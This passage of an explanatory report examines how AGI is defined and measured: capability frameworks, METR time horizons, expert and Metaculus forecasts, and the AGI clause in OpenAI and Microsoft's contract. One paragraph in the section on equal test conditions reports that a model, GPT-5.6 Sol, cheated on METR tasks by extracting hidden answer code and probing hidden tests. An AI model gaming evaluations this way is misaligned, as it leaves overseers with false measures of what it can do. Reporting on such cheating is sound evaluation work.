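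| 90th percentile or better on most abilities | Pass |
| 99th percentile or better on most abilities | Fail |
| Median or better on all ten | Fail |
| 99th percentile or better on all ten | Fail |

Suppose these are percentiles of skilled adults and each ability accounts for a tenth of the tasks in a test. If a system has to reach a level on 90% of tasks, this system is an Expert AGI. If it has to do so on 95%, the weak ability counts, and the system drops two levels to Emerging.

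Morris and colleagues decline to set this percentage. They mention 90% only as an example, and expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since people also have weak spots and are still generally intelligent. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. A system that is weak at learning new skills, which they call a key prerequisite for generality, might not count as general at all.

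In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues changed both the comparison group and the rule for passing, although Morris and Legg co-wrote both papers. Burnell and colleagues use one representative sample of adults with a secondary education for every test, instead of a different skilled group for each task. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, but also the knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling and adult life.

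This framework describes the invented system much less favorably. Because the system is below the median on one ability, it counts as having "significant cognitive weaknesses", however well it does on the other nine. But neither framework is stricter in every case. This one uses adults in general as the comparison, and they are easier to outperform than skilled adults, but it also requires a system to do well on all ten abilities rather than most of them.

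The broader sample suits the 2026 framework, which tests faculties such as attention and memory that aren't specific to any profession. The sample is less suitable for finding the limits of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are above the 99th percentile, and they probably include few of the world's best mathematicians or lawyers. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to measure.

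### Degrees of generality

The 2023 scale has six levels of performance but only two categories of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the scale a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees. A chess program and a self-driving car are both narrow, but driving takes a much wider range of skills. Knowing this difference would help regulators forecast a system's effects, because problems with a more general system can spread across more parts of the economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore propose six levels of generality.

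| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

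They also rate autonomy separately, because a system can be highly autonomous without being very general. Waymo's car scores 4 out of 5 for autonomy, higher than either language model, but only 2 out of 5 for generality.

The graded scale improves on a choice between narrow and general, but its levels are uneven. G.3 covers systems that handle anywhere from a handful of domains to nearly half of them. ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet share that level, partly because the scale does not specify how well a system has to perform. Its terms "master" and "successfully operate" could mean matching a beginner or a leading expert. The invented system would reach G.4 if success meant performing at the median, but not if it meant performing at the 99th percentile. The scale therefore needs a separate pass mark, such as the percentiles that Morris and colleagues use.

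### Reliability

People who hire a translator or an accountant care how often the work is right, as well as how good it is at its best. A pass mark therefore needs to specify a success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how much difference the required rate makes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon on a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, in which success becomes less likely as the human time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon measures a task's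 difficulty in human time, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

A simple version of the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls. Any two horizons determine the curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports two horizons for Opus 4.5, and a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5. These values are as first published, and METR has since enlarged its task set.

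| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.58 |

Opus 4.5's time horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50% reliability, but only two minutes longer at 80%. How big an advance this was depends on how often a user needs the work to be right.

Many jobs require far more than 80% reliability. Extending the two curves gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. The newer model gets the shorter horizon, which is a good reason not to trust the curves so far beyond the data. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others, but they could still be very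 short for years.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from tasks it always failed. An employer who knew which tasks those were could give them to someone else and get much better results than the overall rate suggests.

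The time horizon also leaves out how often people succeed. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, much as ARC Prize's baseline excludes players who gave up on a level. If half of the professionals failed at a two-hour task, a model that succeeded half the time would be as reliable as they were. Without the human success rate, a 50% horizon of two hours does not show whether a model is at human level on two-hour tasks.

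METR's professionals have an average of about five years' relevant experience, but they don't know the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in their usual job. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. The human baseline therefore depends on familiarity with the work as well as on skill.

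Estimates of long horizons are also very uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of the test were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated that allowing for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

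Agents do less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October its agents could complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of under three hours, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks eight months earlier. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

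In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap at 80% reliability is widening. He attributes the gap partly to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The comparison is still rough, since OpenAI estimated the human times for its tasks and its research is hardly typical of work in general.

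METR has begun to add less tidy tasks to its measurements, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks included designing tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work like this, a required success rate means little until someone specifies how good an answer has to be and who decides.

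### The model or the whole system

An AI product is a model together with its instructions, tools and memory, so a definition has to specify which of these are part of the candidate. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including whatever is built in. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Testing a model without its usual tools would also give a poor idea of what customers get. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has specialised parts, and nobody tests these separately to decide whether a person is intelligent.

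The drawback is that the verdict then applies only to a particular combination of parts, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, its score measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. An employer may not care about the difference, but a researcher studying memory has to turn search off.

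METR treats the harness as part of the system but limits how much anyone can tailor it. METR tries out a harness on a small set of practice tasks, fixes any obvious problems and then runs the model on a separate, larger set. This seems a sensible compromise, since the system gets a fair chance to perform well without help designed for the test questions.

A system's rating can depend on who uses it. Morris and colleagues suggested that DALL-E 2 was an Expert system in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Their principle of "potential, not deployment" supports the higher rating, but their principle of ecological validity supports the lower one. A definition could avoid this conflict by specifying who operates the system, such as a typical customer or a trained engineer.

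### The same conditions for people

A human baseline is a fair comparison only if people take the test under similar conditions to the models. Burnell and colleagues require this, and METR generally gives the professionals it tests the same instructions and resources as the models.

People and AI systems cannot always be tested under identical conditions. People read text with their eyes, whereas a language model receives it directly as data. Burnell and colleagues ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it in visual form. This standard compares understanding, but the model keeps the advantage of not having to recognise letters on a page.

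The rules also have to be the same for the model and the people it is compared with, which is difficult to enforce. METR began measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it built tricks into its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts (METR, 2026). An examiner would normally disqualify a person who did this, but METR thinks the wording of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Failing every such run might therefore partly penalise the model for its instructions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication.

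Equal time is harder to define than equal tools. An AI agent that works several times faster than a person could use the time left over to try again. If a perfect checker picked out the successes, GPT-5's success rate on METR's two-hour tasks could rise from about half to about two thirds, but no further, because it failed every attempt at the other third. Limiting each side to one attempt therefore favours people, while allowing two hours each favours the machine. Employers would probably prefer the two-hour test if checking the results took little effort, but much professional work is hard to check.

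It is also unclear whether the people in a baseline should be allowed to use AI. Morris and colleagues think it depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a modern car that has the usual safety aids, since that is what it would replace. The same reasoning would allow an accountant to use their usual software.

But when that software includes the AI being tested, the threshold rises as the AI improves. Suppose an accountant gets 80% of tax returns right alone and 92% right with an AI that scores 85% by itself. The AI outperforms the accountant working alone but not the accountant using it. A better version might score 93% but raise the accountant to 96%, so it would still fail. The AI could keep improving for years without passing, as long as the accountant still caught some of its mistakes. A definition that allows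 people to use AI therefore has to specify which version, or it will test whether people can still improve on the AI's work.

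## How forecasting questions fix the threshold

A forecast of AGI needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. If two people bet on AGI by 2030 without agreeing on a definition, they could look at the same system in 2031 and both claim to have won. Once they write down a rule, they are betting on whether a system will satisfy it, even if the rule fits their idea of AGI badly. The rule then serves as a working definition of AGI, even if its author didn't intend it as one.

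AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, describes human-level AI in a sentence or two and names no one to judge whether it has arrived, since a survey doesn't have to settle whether a forecast came true. The forecasting site Metaculus lists specific tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute relies on the majority view of a panel. Central forecasts from the three sources range from 2027 to 2098.

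### Every task and every occupation

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked about two milestones:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
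- Full automation of labour arrives when it would be possible to build machines that do every occupation better than people and at lower cost.

Both questions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For both, respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey questions did not require deployment.

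These thresholds are much higher than the one in OpenAI's charter, because they require every task or occupation instead of "most" valuable work, and neither excludes physical work. Requiring everything also makes the date depend on whatever machines learn last. Suppose there were 100 tasks, each with an independent 99% chance of being feasible by 2050. The chance that all 100 are feasible by then is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

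Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which may not be the year any respondent would have chosen. If one researcher thinks HLMI is 90% likely by 2040 and another thinks it is 10% likely, their average is 50% in 2040, although neither thinks HLMI is 50% likely by then.

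The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour.

### A gap of about 70 years

The two milestones should arrive at about the same time. A nurse's job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do the nurse's job too. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they do not know what explains it.

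AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned each participant either the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the one about full automation, so the gap between the two forecast dates can't come from asking different kinds of expert. The HLMI forecast used 1,714 answers and the full automation forecast used 774. Because each participant got only one of the questions, nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

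Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could make the HLMI forecasts somewhat earlier, but it would explain most of the 70-year gap only if respondents expected a very long disruption.

The lead-up to the other question seems a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for it. This probably focused their attention on the hardest case, while people who read "every task" may have pictured typical tasks. Some may also have thought that a job involves more than its tasks, or mistakenly considered when employers would actually replace people.

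Another result from the survey agrees better with the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is only rough support, since progress in an area may not continue steadily and HLMI requires success in every area.

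Even the form of the answer affected the date. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the 50% point was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied probabilities.

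AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the survey in September 2026. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
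| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest gap is the smallest, but the researchers still can't fully explain it. The answers also predate GPT-5 and all later models. About 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from.

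One response to the gap is to treat both questions as attempts to measure the same thing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to give a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is less misleading than giving 2047 alone, since it doesn't favour one wording. But the 55-year range reflects the unexplained gap between the questions as well as researchers' uncertainty about AI.

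### The Metaculus tests

Metaculus has to close its questions eventually, so it can't use a phrase like "every task", which nobody could check. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) instead requires a system to pass four tests, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
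- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense with ambiguous sentences. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the system has to work out what "it" is.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- Learn to explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, with less than 100 hours of play.

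The rules describe these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, although by definition three quarters of students score below the required mark on the SAT. A single "unified" system has to pass them all. According to the wording that the designer Andy Matuschak copied into his notes, "unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game.

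A separate question, on the "first general AI system", has harder requirements, which Longterm Wiki reproduces:

- Pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions, with suitable robot hardware.
- Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
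- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

The MMLU requirement sets both an average and a minimum score. The system has to pass all four tests, so exceptional programming can't make up for poor model-building.

The prediction market Manifold has copied this question as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which can be settled in three ways: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle the question by credibly announcing that its system meets these criteria, but not by announcing only that it has built "AGI".

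### Which requirements current systems meet

Current models meet the written-exam requirements more clearly than the others.

| Requirement | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | |
| Loebner-type Turing test | Disputed; the contest no longer runs |
| Winograd schemas | Probably met |
| SAT mathematics from images | Almost certainly met |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | No known qualifying run |
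| **First general AI system** | |
| Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No known pass |
| Model car | No known demonstration |
| MMLU | Average met; minimum in every subject less clear |
| APPS | Probably met, but developers rarely report it now |

According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thinks the Atari game is the only requirement of the weaker threshold that current systems haven't met. That seems too generous on the Turing test. No program ever won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest last held in 2019. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Turing test requirement as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, but the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test faced students and online workers, who mostly made small talk.

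*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can keep pressing on it, whereas an exam's questions stay the same however a system answers.

The video game may remain unsolved under these conditions largely because developers gain little from publishing a result on a game from 1984. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a leading model could learn a game with 24 rooms. The model car requires a robot with capable hands, so a system could meet every cognitive definition of AGI without resolving the question.

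Old benchmarks can also contain errors that the rules don't allow for. If more than a quarter of the answer key for one MMLU subject were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score below 75% and fail.

The weaker question also has the opposite problem, because a system could pass without being very general. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, a forum comment, describes how a developer could train GPT-5 further on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the game. The result would satisfy the "unified" clause, because it would still be one system that could explain its answers, but the extra training might make it worse at everything else. The argument works well for those three tests and less well for a Turing test, where the judge can bring up anything.

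### The Metaculus dates

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecast date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell to October 2042 and then January 2026. January 2026 passed with the question still open. In June 2026 the date on Metaculus was 23 June 2028, more than two years later than the earlier forecast, although models had become far stronger in the meantime.

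The change in Metaculus forecasts since October 2025 suggests a reason. The forecasts then were 17 October 2027 for the weaker threshold and June 2033 for the stronger one. The first date is now only six weeks earlier, while the second is more than two and a half years earlier. If forecasters were thinking only about ability, progress should probably have affected both. They may now expect the weaker question's resolution to depend mainly on when someone runs an old game and a discontinued contest.

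### A majority of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses a panel to avoid relying on tests that become outdated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute also surveys "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments.

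*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI counts as having arrived when most panellists agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

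That assumption matters when comparing dates. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. Group medians can't be multiplied this exactly, but without the assumption the experts' date would be later than 2050.

A panel can take account of evidence that no question-writer foresaw, and it doesn't need anyone to restart a discontinued contest. However, its members have to predict one another's opinions as well as progress in AI. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2040. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report because of an error about a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own views, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

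### How much of the disagreement is about wording

| Question | What a system has to do | Who decides | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests on a screen | Metaculus, under the question's rules | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass four harder tests, one with a robot | Metaculus, under the question's rules | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Nobody | 2042 |
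| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Majority of a panel | 2047 or 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Nobody | 2098 |

The dates span 71 years, and the dates from two questions in the same AI Impacts survey are 56 years apart. How researchers ask the question, including what they ask just before it, can therefore explain most of the range. Without the question on full automation, the dates span 23 years.

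Those 23 years are much harder to explain, because the forecasts differ in several ways at once. The central date for HLMI is 12 years later than the one for Metaculus's stronger threshold, but AI Impacts asked published researchers in 2024, while Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone and updates them continually. The dates also don't simply follow the difficulty of the definitions. The institute's experts gave a later date than the one for HLMI, even though the institute's definition excludes physical work, which should make it easier to meet. The high pass mark, the need for a majority and the choice of experts could all have contributed.

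A lower threshold seems to produce earlier forecasts. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The poll was small, and its respondents may differ from those in the other surveys, so the earlier dates can't be attributed to the definition alone.

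Forecasts also differ for reasons other than wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier under the same definition. In all three surveys up to 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

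To find out how much of the remaining 23 years comes from definitions, researchers would have to randomly split one group of forecasters and give each part a different definition but the same instructions and answer format.

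## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The definition of AGI mattered a great deal to OpenAI and Microsoft because their 2019 contract tied Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI. They changed the arrangement in 2023 and again in 2025, and in April 2026 they removed most or all of it.

### The 2019 agreement

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but needed much more money than donations brought in. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. When OpenAI announced the investment that July, it wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which implied that AGI itself would stay outside the deal.

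In an August 2018 term sheet quoted in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI had already advised investors to think of their money as a donation because nobody could know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also put its duty to its mission ahead of any duty to make a profit.

The contract with Microsoft became public only when Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, took both companies to court over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Hayden Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) that the 36-page agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

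This is the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that the contract refers to "a system" instead of "systems", which seems to rule out counting many specialised programs together. The charter's other ambiguities remain, although other parts of the contract may have narrowed them.

OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, which would have cut Microsoft off from future models, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Other accounts describe a bigger loss. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. GeekWire's version fits the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" better, since a licence for earlier technology would presumably still cover models built before the declaration. Under that reading, Microsoft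 could have kept selling those models, but they would soon have become outdated.

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests the clause was probably an easy concession for Microsoft in 2019, because AGI seemed remote and the company was getting immediate access to technology it wanted.

### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that it owed its earliest investors, or about $100 billion. The Information based this on documents OpenAI had given to investors. Neither company seems to have published the clause.

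The $100 billion was probably an extra condition, although people often describe it as the whole definition. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the $100 billion. The words "only when" also suggest that profit was necessary but not sufficient.

The figure came from the caps on investors' returns. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion. An unofficial dossier on the case, Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, cites a court order for the breakdown of that total.

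| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Target return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| **Total** | **$13 billion** | **$92 billion** | |

The condition meant that Microsoft couldn't lose its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they could claim, which is a sensible protection for an investor. Nobody had estimated how much money a generally intelligent machine would make. According to the dossier, the $60 billion target was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. If the AGI test followed the targets, the first increase would have raised the threshold by $12 billion for reasons unrelated to AI.

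Profit is easier to verify than intelligence because accountants know how to measure it. But the reported condition was the *ability* to generate profit, which can only be forecast until the money has come in. OpenAI was losing money when The Information published its report and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. The two companies could have argued for years about whether its systems had the ability to earn $100 billion eventually.

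Even profit actually earned would have been poor evidence of general intelligence, since narrow products also make money. The reported threshold had no stated deadline, so a narrow product earning $10 billion a year would have reached it in a decade. The charter's wording would still have disqualified that product, but a highly capable system that made little money would have failed the reported test.

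Other industries accept similar errors to gain certainty. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. Vague terms in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. Many bonds now use a measurement that everyone can agree on, such as the wind speed at a particular place, even though a storm could flatten a town without reaching the required speed at the gauge.

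### Bargaining over a declaration

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were in conflict over the clause. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, thought they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that AI could reach such a threshold, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

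The reports don't explain how OpenAI could have been close to declaring AGI if it also had to show that it could make $100 billion. OpenAI may have planned to rely on forecasts of future profit, or the contract may have set different conditions for different rights. The strength of OpenAI's legal position is hard to judge without the full text of the contract.

OpenAI could use the threat of declaring AGI as leverage even if the declaration would have been wrong. Suppose Microsoft's future rights were worth $50 billion to it and there was a 20% chance that a court would uphold a declaration. Removing the clause would then be worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft, even if its own experts were sure that the system wasn't AGI. If AGI were defined precisely and the system clearly didn't meet the definition, the chance would be close to zero, and removing the clause would be worth almost nothing.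 OpenAI therefore gained bargaining power from the vagueness of the term as well as from the speed of its research.

Microsoft could threaten to block OpenAI's restructuring. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. GeekWire found that Microsoft had provided 85% of the money from limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions, and a Microsoft executive testified that its approval rights covered the conversion. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year. This made Microsoft's threat more immediate than OpenAI's, which was to end Microsoft's access at some uncertain date.

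### The expert panel

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI would still decide whether to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. GeekWire instead describes the panel as making the declaration itself. Under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process, and it was not required to do so.

The new terms also reduced what Microsoft could lose. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and now cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft could try to build AGI alone or with other partners.

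Microsoft would still lose some important rights when AGI was reached, including its exclusive licence and its exclusive right to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first. These methods were defined to include models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, so after a successful declaration OpenAI could apparently have withheld its most advanced models from Microsoft by not releasing them.

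OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. At that level, each year of delay in verifying AGI would have cost OpenAI over $4 billion, and more as sales grew. The panel would have been under heavy pressure from OpenAI to decide quickly and from Microsoft to keep asking for evidence.

A panel could have prevented OpenAI's board from judging its own claim, but it could not have made the definition clearer. The companies did not announce who would choose the members, how many would have to agree or what evidence they would see. To apply the charter wording, the panel would have needed a list of work, a group of people to compare the machine with and a rule for weighting the work. Weighting by wages instead of hours can reverse the verdict on the same machine, so the choice of rule could have affected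 billions of dollars.

The members would also have needed access to OpenAI's unreleased models and enough time to test them on long, realistic work. Many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies, own shares in them or receive funding from them. Some of these problems matter less in a forecasting survey, because no contract depends on the panel's opinion. Under the AGI clause, the losing side would have had good reason to challenge the members' independence and methods in court.

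The two chief executives were already using very different standards for AGI. Reuters reports that Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Nadella preferred to look for 10% annual growth in the world economy, which would be extraordinary. Each man's standard suited his company, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Both may have believed what they said, but the panel could not have satisfied both men.

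On 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They wanted to reassure people that OpenAI's new funding and its partnership with Amazon, announced the same day, had not altered their agreement. The statement did not quote the definition, so outsiders still could not tell whether the panel would apply only the charter wording or also the reported profit condition.

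A large part of Amazon's contribution under its deal with OpenAI could also depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when AGI arrives, because he expected it soon. The reported Amazon condition would be consistent with his statement, because it would start a payment when AGI is achieved rather than end a licence.

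### What the April 2026 amendment changed

Two months later the companies rewrote the contract again. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The payments would stay at the same percentage, up to a total that neither company disclosed. Microsoft would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI. The announcement didn't mention AGI or the expert panel.

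| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Hosting of OpenAI's interface for other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
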